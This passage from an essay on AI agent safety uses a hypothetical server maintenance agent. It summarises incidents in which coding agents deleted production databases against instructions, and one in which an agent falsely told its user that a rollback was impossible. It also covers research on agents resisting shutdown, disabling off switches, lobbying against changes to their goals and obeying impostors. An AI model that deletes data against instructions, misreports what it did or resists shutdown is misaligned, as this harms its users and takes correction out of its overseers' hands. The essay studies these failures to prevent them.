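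In STPA, a controller's process model is its picture of the thing it controls, and Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when this model is wrong. The lander's model was wrong about its height. The maintenance agent's process model consists of the assumptions about the server that its next command depends on. Because the agent's code is also on the disk it controls, the usual diagram would be misleading here. It shows the controller and the controlled process in separate boxes, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The builder should add an arrow from the delete command back to the agent.

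### The maintenance agent's list

Four hazards are enough for the maintenance agent:

- **H1:** the agent cannot run or use its tools.
- **H2:** nobody can recover data that somebody needs.
- **H3:** other programs on the server cannot do their work.
- **H4:** the overseers cannot see what the agent is doing or cannot stop it.

An STPA entry for an unsafe command has five parts: the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "the maintenance agent / gives / the delete command / when the directory contains its own start-up program / H1". The entry needs the context because nobody would build in a command that was unsafe in every context. The table below shortens these entries and adds the ratings. H1 means harm to the agent itself.

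| Kind of error | What the agent does | What follows | Severity | Reversible? | When somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Deletes nothing while the disk fills, because any large file might matter | Other programs stop saving data, and the agent cannot save its notes (H1, H3) | Medium | Yes, except for data that no program managed to save | Within hours |
| Wrongly given | Deletes the directory with its own start-up program | It finishes the job but does not start the next morning (H1) | Medium | Yes, from a copy elsewhere | Next morning |
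| Wrongly given | Clears a "cache" that holds its login for the message channel | Its warnings reach nobody (H1, H4) | High | Yes, by a person | When somebody wonders why it is quiet |
| Wrongly given | Deletes the only copy of an encryption key | The backups become unreadable (H2) | High | No | Perhaps months later, when somebody needs a backup |
| Mistimed | Deletes the old backup before the new one is complete | If the disk fails in between, there is no backup (H2) | High | No, if the disk fails | When the disk fails |
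| Mistimed | Deletes a log that another program is still writing | The space stays occupied, so the agent deletes more files (H2, H3) | Medium | Partly | Within days |
| Stopped too soon | Breaks off a copy to another disk, then deletes the originals | Some files are missing or incomplete (H2) | High | Only from a backup | When somebody opens one |
| Lasts too long | Leaves a clean-up script running with no stopping condition | Weeks later the script deletes new files, including the agent's notes (H1, H2) | High | Partly | Weeks later |

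An agent that misunderstands how running programs affect disk space can make matters worse. Unix-like systems free the space of a deleted file only when every program that has it open closes it. If the agent deletes a 2 GB log that a program still has open, it will find no more free space than before. If it concludes that it hasn't deleted enough, it will start deleting files that it had sensibly left alone.

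The builder can turn each entry into a requirement by reversing it, as in "no deletion may remove the last copy of a key". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a particular solution at this stage, because a better one may turn up later.

### Checking the list against accidents

Developers can test such a list against reports of real accidents if the reports include what the agent wrongly assumed. That assumption is often the hardest part to establish, because the only explanation may be one the agent gave afterward.

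In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the agent recognised that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed moving the files to a new folder instead. The command to create that folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name, so each file moved replaces the one before. The database's *Incident 1178* reports that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to reverse them failed. The table lists an interrupted copy but not a missing folder. STPA's fourth step might have added that case, since it covers commands that have no effect.

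The same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding service Replit. He had told its agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he found the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze. It remains unclear why, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an "agent in development" had deleted production data, so the agent may have treated the live database as a working copy.

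A second error is better documented. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, and he recovered the data. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, so a builder should not fill in the "Reversible?" column by asking the agent. Masad later announced several safeguards, which Fortune (2025) lists, including automatic separation of development and production databases.

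In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all volume-level backups of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to run their businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to the hosting company Railway removed both. The agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It deleted a storage volume to solve the problem, presumably assuming that this would affect only staging. Chandler (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked.

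The people involved had not realised that an access token the agent found would allow such a deletion, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The Verge treats the details with caution, because some of them come from the chatbot itself, and adds that the data was eventually recovered. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway asked for no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The aircraft with the faulty batteries had a similar flaw. Leveson and Thomas describe how a battery malfunction shut down the power unit for the system that was meant to clear smoke after such a malfunction.

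The table fails this test because, although it covers the loss of an old backup and of an encryption key, every entry is written as if the agent could damage only its own server. The list of credentials should have recorded what each one allows, including the ones nobody meant the agent to use.

None of these three accidents did much harm to the agent itself. The best evidence of that kind of harm comes from Shapira and colleagues. The agent that disabled its email client assumed that resetting the client would also erase the secret message. It reported the message as deleted, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the client by hand. Before the reset, the agent had asked for confirmation from the researcher who wanted the message gone rather than from the owner, who stood to lose something.

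In another test, a researcher changed his display name to the owner's. The agent noticed the trick in a channel where it had already dealt with him, because his user number was the same. In a new private channel, it accepted the name as proof. It then followed his instructions to delete its memory, its tool settings and the file that defined its character, and to hand over administrative access. The delete commands worked as intended, and the agent's only mistake was about who was giving the orders. The table doesn't cover this case either, because all eight rows begin with a legitimate request to free disk space.

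The accident most like the maintenance agent's is also the least certain. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that on 21 July 2026 Google's Antigravity agent erased the main drive of the Windows laptop it was working on. The user had been running routine downloads and map processing. The post describes the loss of the operating system and all personal files as irreversible. If this account is accurate, the agent destroyed its own host, but the account comes from one user, is unverified, and does not establish what the agent had assumed.

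### How often models take destructive actions

Accident reports don't show how often accidents happen, but AI companies publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes a test of whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. *GPT-5.5* (2026), a set of notes on the launch and the card, gives a score of 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.86. The score for "perfect reversion", in which the model undoes its own changes without destroying the user's work, rose from 0.18 to 0.52. If these scores are shares of test cases, the model still failed at perfect reversion about half the time. The list of hazards should therefore include an agent's attempts to repair its mistakes.

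*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in the coding tool Claude Code, Mythos Preview had destructive rates of 18–25%, against 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident. These figures come from tests with a prefill, in which the testers write the start of the model's output and the model continues it. They measure how readily a model continues a bad course of action, so they are probably far above the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's completions. That figure covers different behaviour from the test rates, and an agent may produce thousands of completions in a week.

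OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. On OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra, according to the software firm Tenten. With a feature called Auto-Review, the figures were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. Auto-Review removed about four fifths of Sol's unintended behaviour but only a quarter of Astra's, perhaps because the remaining cases are harder to catch. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic still describes Claude Mythos 5 as sometimes taking reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

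These percentages show that destructive errors are common enough in testing to justify making a list. But a builder cannot enter any of them in the table as the chance that a given command will do harm, because the tests differ from one another and from the builder's server, and none of the figures separates damage to the agent from damage to others.

### Hazards nobody thought of

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. In every comparison they know of, it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more. Some of the systems had already had an accident unknown to the analysts, and only STPA found its cause. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's advocates, who presented some of the comparisons at workshops devoted to it.

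Even a thorough analysis starts from the commands and surroundings that the analysts can name. Their handbook includes a case from the Washington state ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars on board, and ferry traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as its designers intended, but they had presumably never considered a car on a ferry.

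Agents that write their own tools can add commands to the list after the analysis is over. For example, the AI Scientist, an automated research system, edited a script so that it kept relaunching itself. Other agents use their existing tools in ways that a review would be unlikely to predict. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent called Flux read its own earlier chat messages as coming from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion.

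The builder can still watch for the hazards directly. STPA defines a hazard as a state, whatever its cause, so a monitor can check every few minutes that the agent's start-up program exists, that the encryption key is readable and that test messages reach the overseers. These checks will also detect damage from actions nobody foresaw, but only afterwards, which is too late for a key with no second copy. They also cannot cover anything the builder forgot to list as worth protecting.

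## Making the agent avoid its own destruction without resisting shutdown

To prevent such damage instead of finding it afterwards, the agent has to foresee that a command would end its own operation and count that as a loss. This foresight is difficult even for AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, which has unlimited computing power.

### The anvil problem

AIXI values an action by working out which percepts (observations paired with rewards) might come next, then which action would be best after each of them, and so on up to its horizon. This calculation assumes that AIXI will carry out the best action at every later step. A maintenance agent that planned this way might predict that deleting the largest directory would free ten gigabytes, then plan the next day's work, even though that directory contains its planning program.

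*Anvil Problem*, a short reference entry, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing this out. He predicted that AIXI and a computable version of it would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXI can consider an environment in which all reward stops once the anvil falls, but not that the reward stops because the anvil has smashed the computer running AIXI. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of them contains AIXI.

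An agent could learn about large damage from small damage if it could recognize when the world had interfered with its actions. If a technician touches a robot's circuits and its arm jerks, an engineer can guess what dropping an anvil on them would do. AIXI would record the jerk as a poor action of its own and learn nothing about circuits. *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that a different definition of how AIXI continues after such actions may solve the problem in practice. The agent would work out from its percepts what it should have done, and treat any difference from what it did as something the world did to it. Engineers would still have to tamper with the agent harmlessly before it could learn this way.

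*The Problem with AIXI* points out that punishing AIXI after the anvil has landed is useless. It also reports Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and lower the reward as it starts to lift the anvil. This should work for any danger the watcher recognises in time, but the watcher would not recognise most of what a newly written script might do.

Nobody seems to have proved that AIXI would drop the anvil. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn such claims into theorems. They study a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and its percepts as a single sequence. In their simplest environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions joint AIXI never settles on this rule, because the probability it gives to the correct digit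 keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce this worst-case sequence. They also prove that in environments without randomness, the failure disappears if the designer rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Both theorems concern whether an agent that treats its own actions as part of the world can still learn how the world responds. Neither shows an agent destroying itself. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the device. This agent can consider environments that include itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, mainly to explain how such agents could predict one another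 and cooperate.

### Writing down the agent's end

The probabilities in AIXI's model may add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and the halting problem means that no procedure can remove them all. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death here means that the agent receives no further percepts. It then takes no further actions, because its policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept.

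Suppose the maintenance agent is considering a deletion. It expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.3. These probabilities add up to 0.9, so the agent gives itself a 0.1 chance of dying. The expected reward for this step is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75.

A designer can also describe death as a trap state. If the missing 0.1 goes to this state and the reward there is 0, the sum becomes

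0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75.

Later steps work the same way, since a dead agent adds nothing to the total under either description. Martin and colleagues prove that each policy has the same value under both descriptions, so an agent that maximises value will behave the same way under both. It therefore doesn't need anything in its code labelled "death" to avoid dying.

This doesn't solve the anvil problem. AIXI can now represent that its percepts may stop, but it still has no reason to connect that with its hardware. Neither description covers partial damage, after which the agent carries on and chooses badly. The rescaling that helps joint AIXI learn would also remove the missing probability, so a designer who used it would have to add the death state by hand.

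### Subtracting one from every reward

When death is modeled as missing probability, adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is best, because the implicit reward for being dead stays at 0 while the other rewards change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

Say the maintenance agent earns 0.8 at every step for as long as it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its discounted total is 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8, and a fatal command is worth 0. The designer then subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the agent earns −0.2 per step:

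| | Original rewards | Every reward minus 1 | Every reward minus 1, with an explicit death state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Give the fatal command | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| What the agent does | Keeps working | Destroys itself | Keeps working |

In the last column, the designer models death as a state, so the reward for death drops to −1 with the others. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for agents that know their environment. If no reward is negative and the agent has something to gain by living, it avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available.

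A penalty meant to make an agent hurry can make it prefer crashing to finishing its task. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for finishing. Thirty steps from the end, finishing is worth 20 − 30 = −10 (ignoring the discount), while a crash that ends the run is worth 0. The designer can fix this by giving the crash an explicit penalty, worse than any total the agent could expect from continuing.

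Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards on purpose, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it became a threat to people. They admit that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. On a shared server, this objection looks decisive in practice, since the agent's quickest method might be to wipe the disk.

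Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next as it is to treat it as death. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that assumed the worst about the missing 0.1 would behave as before, because the worst it could get is 0. If rewards run from −1 to 0, it would assume −1 and would no longer be attracted to the missing probability.

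### Why survivors become overconfident

An agent can't learn from its own death, so surviving can make it underestimate danger. Suppose the maintenance agent starts by giving equal weight to two descriptions of its server. In one, each new command has a 1 in 100 chance of being fatal. The other is identical except that no command is fatal. Each command the agent survives shifts some weight to the safe description, and the agent can't survive to observe anything that would shift it back. After 100 commands, the weight on the risky description has fallen from 50% to 27%, and after 500 commands to 0.7%. If the server really is risky, the next command still has a 1% chance of being fatal, but after 500 commands the agent estimates that chance at less than 0.01%.

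Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its risk goes to zero for the course of action it actually follows, whatever the true risk is. An agent that estimates its risk as low has less reason to take precautions, so a long record of survival can lead it to take larger risks.

The exception is a belief about a danger that the agent never tests. Experience can't correct such a belief, just as it can't correct a dogmatic prior. In another of their examples, an agent that never jumps off a cliff keeps whatever fear of the cliff it started with. A well-founded warning given at the start can therefore last if the agent obeys it.

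The operator can judge the risk to the agent better than the agent can, because the operator sees what happens to every copy. If 1,000 copies ran on equally risky servers, about 993 would be gone after 500 commands, and each of the seven survivors would consider its server safe. The agent's risk estimates should therefore account for losses across all copies, because no single copy could correct them from its own experience.

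### An agent that learns a model of itself

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the same flaw in the standard equations: they calculate future value on the assumption that the agent won't change, so they can't represent damage to the agent or the benefit of protecting itself. Hibbard proposes that the agent use its past experience instead. For each past action, it adds up the discounted value of what followed, up to the present. It then fits a model that predicts this total from the action and the observations, and chooses the action with the highest prediction.

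This procedure does not assume that the agent will act perfectly later. Suppose that in tests the maintenance agent normally frees 10 GB a day, but only 2 GB a day after losing its login. A shortcut would raise the normal figure to 11 GB but lose the login one time in five. On average, the shortcut would free 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 2 = 9.2 GB a day, which is less than 10 GB, so the agent should not take it, and it can make this choice without understanding what a login is.

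The agent needs to have experienced the damage, so Hibbard plans three stages. In the first, the agent only observes while safe stand-ins act for it. In the second, the trainers force damage and self-protective actions on it so that it learns how they affect its results. It chooses all its actions freely only in the third. For the maintenance agent, the second stage could take place on a test server where the trainers revoke its login, fill its disk and corrupt its notes.

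This seems the most practical proposal for the anvil problem, because it treats damage as something to measure. Its weakness is again that an agent's history contains only damage it survived. The trainers can fill that gap with records of copies that were destroyed, entering zero for everything after the fatal command. The agent will still have to generalise from those records to commands that no copy has tried.

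### When protecting itself becomes the agent's main job

Teaching an agent to value its survival also gives it a reason to resist shutdown, because an operator's stop command ends its rewards. In the first column of the table above, the agent gains 8 if it keeps working and 0 if it stops, whether an anvil or an operator stops it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-protection would emerge in most goal-seeking AI systems unless their designers counteracted it, since a system that no longer runs can't pursue its goals. He also expected these systems to protect their goals from change, which matters once an agent can rewrite itself. Since 2025, testers have reported that some language models interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

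An agent may behave this way even if its builder never rewards survival. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes four ideal agents whose code is part of their environment, where other things can overwrite it. Each agent also has a "delusion box", meaning any way of altering its inputs before they arrive. The maintenance agent would have one if it could edit the file it reads to check free disk space.

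| Agent | What it tries to get | What it does with the delusion box | What it does when its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The most reward | Sets its reward to the maximum forever | Guards its code and needs nothing else |
| Goal-seeking | One goal, as soon as possible | Makes the goal appear to be reached | Has to choose between faking the goal and watching for danger |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Guards its code, but its faked inputs hide the dangers |
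| Knowledge-seeking | As much knowledge as possible | Avoids relying on it, since faked inputs teach it nothing | Guards its code in order to go on learning |

Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the reward-seeking agent's code is either the original or a program that always gets a reward of 0. The delusion box lets the original get the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if its code is replaced. Its reward is then 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise, which is also how they define an agent whose only task is to survive. They show this for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect a learning agent to end up the same way.

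The pure survival agent explores poorly. If one of its two actions deletes its code for a single step and then restores it, the agent eventually stops trying that action permanently and misses whatever it might have led to later. Of the other four agents, Ring and Orseau prefer the knowledge-seeking agent for general intelligence. The knowledge-seeking agent would be a poor choice for a live server, because it would learn the most from commands whose results nobody can predict.

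### Paying the agent for being stopped

One way to remove the motive is to make up the agent's loss. Stuart Armstrong developed this idea, and Nate Soares, Armstrong and others examined it in 2015 under the name utility indifference. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives a version with two reward functions. The inner one describes the agent's current job, and the operators can replace it through a terminal, including with one that makes the agent switch itself off. The outer one never changes. It passes on the inner reward, and whenever the operators replace the inner function it adds

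(what the agent expected under the old function) − (what it expects under the new one).

An agent that expects a reward of 8 from continuing to work and 0 from shutting down receives 8 at shutdown. It gets the same total either way, so it gains nothing by interfering with the shutdown.

Holtman tests this on a simulated factory that makes ten cars per step. At first the agent gets 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After its sixth action, the people decide to penalise petrol cars. The agent can delay this change by lobbying, but it makes one fewer petrol car in each step that it lobbies. If two steps of lobbying delay the change by one step, the agent gives up 4 points to earn 20 points in that step instead of 10. Lobbying is therefore the best policy without the balancing term, and if it is effective enough, the people never make the change. Adding the term stops the agent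 from lobbying at all.

However, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown won't necessarily help keep shutdown possible. Holtman proves that his agent acts as if its current reward function will never change, so it has no reason to keep the terminal in working order. He lists several failures that he and others have identified. The agent might take the stop button apart for its parts, build helpers that have no stop button, fail to defend the button against attackers or blackmailers, or dismantle equipment that its current job doesn't need. The maintenance agent could easily make the first mistake, because the script that receives the stop command is a file, and deleting it frees disk space. The balancing term also has to be calculated correctly, which is easy in a toy model of a factory but hard elsewhere.

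### Agents that don't learn from being overruled

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied what an agent learns when a supervisor temporarily takes over its actions. This depends on how the agent's learning rule estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both base the estimate partly on the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action available, while Sarsa uses the one actually taken.

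Suppose a corridor leads to a goal worth 10, and half the time a supervisor stops the agent there, leaving it with nothing. Q-learning values the corridor at 10, because the best next action is to walk on, while Sarsa values it at 5. Only the Sarsa agent has a reason to avoid the corridor or disable the supervisor's switch.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this to every case where the action carried out isn't the one the agent chose, whether because of a supervisor or a damaged motor. Langlois and Everitt trained agents in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable an off switch. In the other, which represents self-inflicted damage, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves went wrong.

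Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. So did a modified Sarsa that learns from the action its policy would choose next, rather than the action that was actually taken. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method that keeps the policies with the highest total reward avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No method got both right, because what makes an agent ignore its supervisor also makes it ignore damage to itself.

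Another of Langlois and Everitt's tests shows why this blindness may be useful. The reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor stepped in whenever a simulation showed the agent would do so. The Q-learning agent kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept catching it. The evolutionary method found a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. That policy earned more reward, but Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that made the flaw obvious.

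They also describe a way to get both results. Q-learning drank the whisky because the designers had told it which moves it actually made, so it didn't treat the stumbling as an effect of the whisky. If the algorithm instead records the move the agent meant to make, the stumbling becomes a consequence of the whisky, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. The designer has to decide which move to record for each kind of intervention, and this works only if each change depends on what the agent would do in that situation and not on its policy as a whole. These tiny worlds, with a table entry for every situation, are also very different from the setting of a language model that can read about its own off switch.

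### Doubt as a reason to accept the switch

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the agent wants what its operator wants but isn't sure what that is, which gives it a reason of its own to leave the switch alone. Suppose the maintenance agent thinks a folder is 60% likely to be rubbish, in which case deleting it is worth 10 to the operator, and 40% likely to be needed, in which case deleting it is worth −20. Deleting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent proposes the deletion and the operator stops it whenever the folder is needed, the value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent is better off with a working switch.

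However, the agent has less reason to wait for the operator as it becomes more certain of its own judgment. An agent that is certain the folder is rubbish expects a value of 10 from deleting it at once. If it also thinks the operator wrongly stops one good deletion in ten, it expects only 9 from waiting, so it has a reason to bypass the switch. Such an agent is most likely to resist when it is confident but wrong, which is when the operator most needs the switch.

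### Accidents and operators

A sensible design protects the agent from its own accidents but not from being shut down by its operators. Langlois and Everitt's whisky result suggests how to train for this. When the agent's own command removes its login, the trainers should record the loss as a consequence of that command. When an operator stops the agent, they should assign that moment the value it would have had if the work had continued. Ending the record there would count all later rewards as zero, which would teach the agent to avoid being stopped just as it avoids destroying itself.

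Damage to the stop mechanism should count as an accident that loses the agent reward. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may otherwise delete the script that receives the stop command. The penalty gives it a reason to leave the script alone, and it still gains nothing by preventing the operator from using the script.

The penalty for self-damage should reflect the operator's loss. If rebuilding the agent takes three hours, the penalty should be about three hours' worth of work. A vast penalty would make almost any precaution worthwhile to the agent, including refusing to work or hiding copies on other machines. Operators who want spare copies should make and store the copies themselves.

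Impostors can also exploit a rule that the agent should defer to its operators. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed his display name and persuaded an agent to delete its own memory. A mistaken stop usually delays work by a few hours, so the agent should comply with a request to stop even when it has some doubt about who is asking. But deleting its memory or credentials may be permanent, so the agent should first require proof of identity through a channel that the person asking can't alter.

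None of these arrangements guarantees that a language model will still distinguish accidental destruction from an operator's shutdown in a situation its trainers didn't foresee. The operator's stop command should therefore go to the program that runs the agent, so that it takes effect whether or not the agent complies.

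## Letting the agent try new things when a mistake may be final

A penalty for self-damage only helps an agent avoid damage it can predict, and the agent has little basis for predicting what a script it has just written will do. An operator could forbid anything new, but would lose the benefit of a creative agent. Unlimited trial and error is no better, because an agent that explores enough to find the best policy in every environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit exploration.

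### Staying where there is a way back

People learning to fly a model helicopter keep it so low at first that it will land safely if they switch it off. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this precaution into a rule. They call an exploration plan safe at level δ if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its starting state with probability at least δ. The agent then picks the safe plan that is expected to yield the most reward and new information.

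The rule covers whole plans because labelling single commands as safe or unsafe doesn't work. If the server keeps three old versions of every file, the maintenance agent can overwrite a file three times and still recover the original, but a fourth overwrite destroys the original. It also isn't enough for a way back to exist. Suppose only one of two backups is sound, the agent can't tell which, and restoring the bad one overwrites the good one. The agent then has only a 50% chance of getting back.

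Deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard, so it can take impossibly long on large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check but rejects some safe plans. They tested it with a simulated rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain. Without the condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 on their scale. With the condition, the reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 98%, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%, but at 100% the rover could not explore at all. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn more, though few owners of a single rover would accept a 30% risk of stranding it.

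The method assumes that the agent's probabilities are roughly right and that it can learn about a place before entering it. A rover can see a slope ahead, and the maintenance agent can list a folder before deleting it, but neither can learn everything that matters in advance. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses another Mars simulation to show that a way back is not enough either. The rover got no protection from checking only for a way back, because its model treated every place as reachable. When it checked only for safe slopes, it soon had no safe path to its next target. On a server, an agent could publish a password file and then delete the published copy. Deleting it would return the server to its starting state, but somebody might have read the passwords.

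### Simulating mistakes and undoing them

An agent can also make its mistakes in a simulation, as long as the simulation matches the world in the ways that matter. Testing a script on a copy of the server will show that it deletes the agent's start-up program, but the copy won't include the colleague who sees the free space and fills it with a database. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that nobody can simulate people accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

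In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train an agent in the real environment with two policies. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy restores the starting state for the next attempt. Before each forward action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover from that action. In the simplest version, this estimate is the probability of getting back to the start. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over.

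In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. Compared with ordinary training, a simulated robot that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets, and another that ran near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up with a higher reward.

The method assumes that the agent can return to the start from at least one state in which it has finished its job. Permanently deleting old logs violates this assumption, so the maintenance agent would have to archive them first. The reset policy also has to learn what it can't undo, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss dangerous states early in training. They train several estimates and can stop the agent if any is low, which should prevent more accidents but slow exploration. None of this helps if the agent deletes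 its own program, because that also stops the reset policy, which is part of the agent.

### Letting a person block actions

Saunders and colleagues put a person between the agent and its environment. They trained agents on three Atari games and declared certain events catastrophic, such as dying on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and permanently took over the blocking.

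The overseen agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, where the dangers were simple, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell fifty-fold, from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000, but that would still be far too many for an agent that can die only once.

Penalties alone did worse. An agent that received large penalties but was free to carry out the catastrophic actions never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, it kept forgetting to avoid them and had to cause more to relearn. This is a good reason to leave the blocker in place after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

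Blocking works only if the person recognises the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues made this easy by choosing catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, and by slowing the games down. A maintenance agent, unlike a self-driving car, can usually wait for approval. However, some of its errors happen long before the damage, as when it deletes an old backup a day before the disk fails. A penalty for blocked actions could also give an agent on a server a reason to disable the blocker, which the Atari agents could not do.

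### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues leave exploration to a mentor. Their idealised agent, Mentee, starts with probabilities over possible environments and over the rules its mentor might follow. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer.

Mentee measures learning by how far new evidence should shift its probabilities. Suppose it wants to know how often a certain clean-up succeeds, and it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The formula gives an expected gain of 0.28 bits from watching the mentor try once. The expected gain from one more attempt falls to 0.058 bits after ten attempts with five successes, and to 0.007 bits after a hundred with fifty successes.

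One demonstration may teach nothing when a whole sequence would teach a lot, so Mentee considers sequences of every length *m*. Its chance of deferring is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × V(m, k)),

where *k* runs from 0 to *m* − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, from *m* steps of mentorship, and η sets how readily it defers. Including past estimates helps it stay with the mentor until a useful sequence is complete. The weights for each *m* add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), and these add up to 1 over all *m*, so the total is never more than 1.

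Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring to its mentor goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, but it would gain an unlimited amount if its chance of deferring kept returning above some fixed level. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would work, and it switches to that policy if its own is worse.

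One experiment placed an approximation of Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 0.2 chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. It did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

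Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may destroy itself when it acts on its own judgment. The proof's guarantee also compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so, like asymptotic optimality, it still holds after Mentee has wiped the server.

### Why asking less and less is usually fatal

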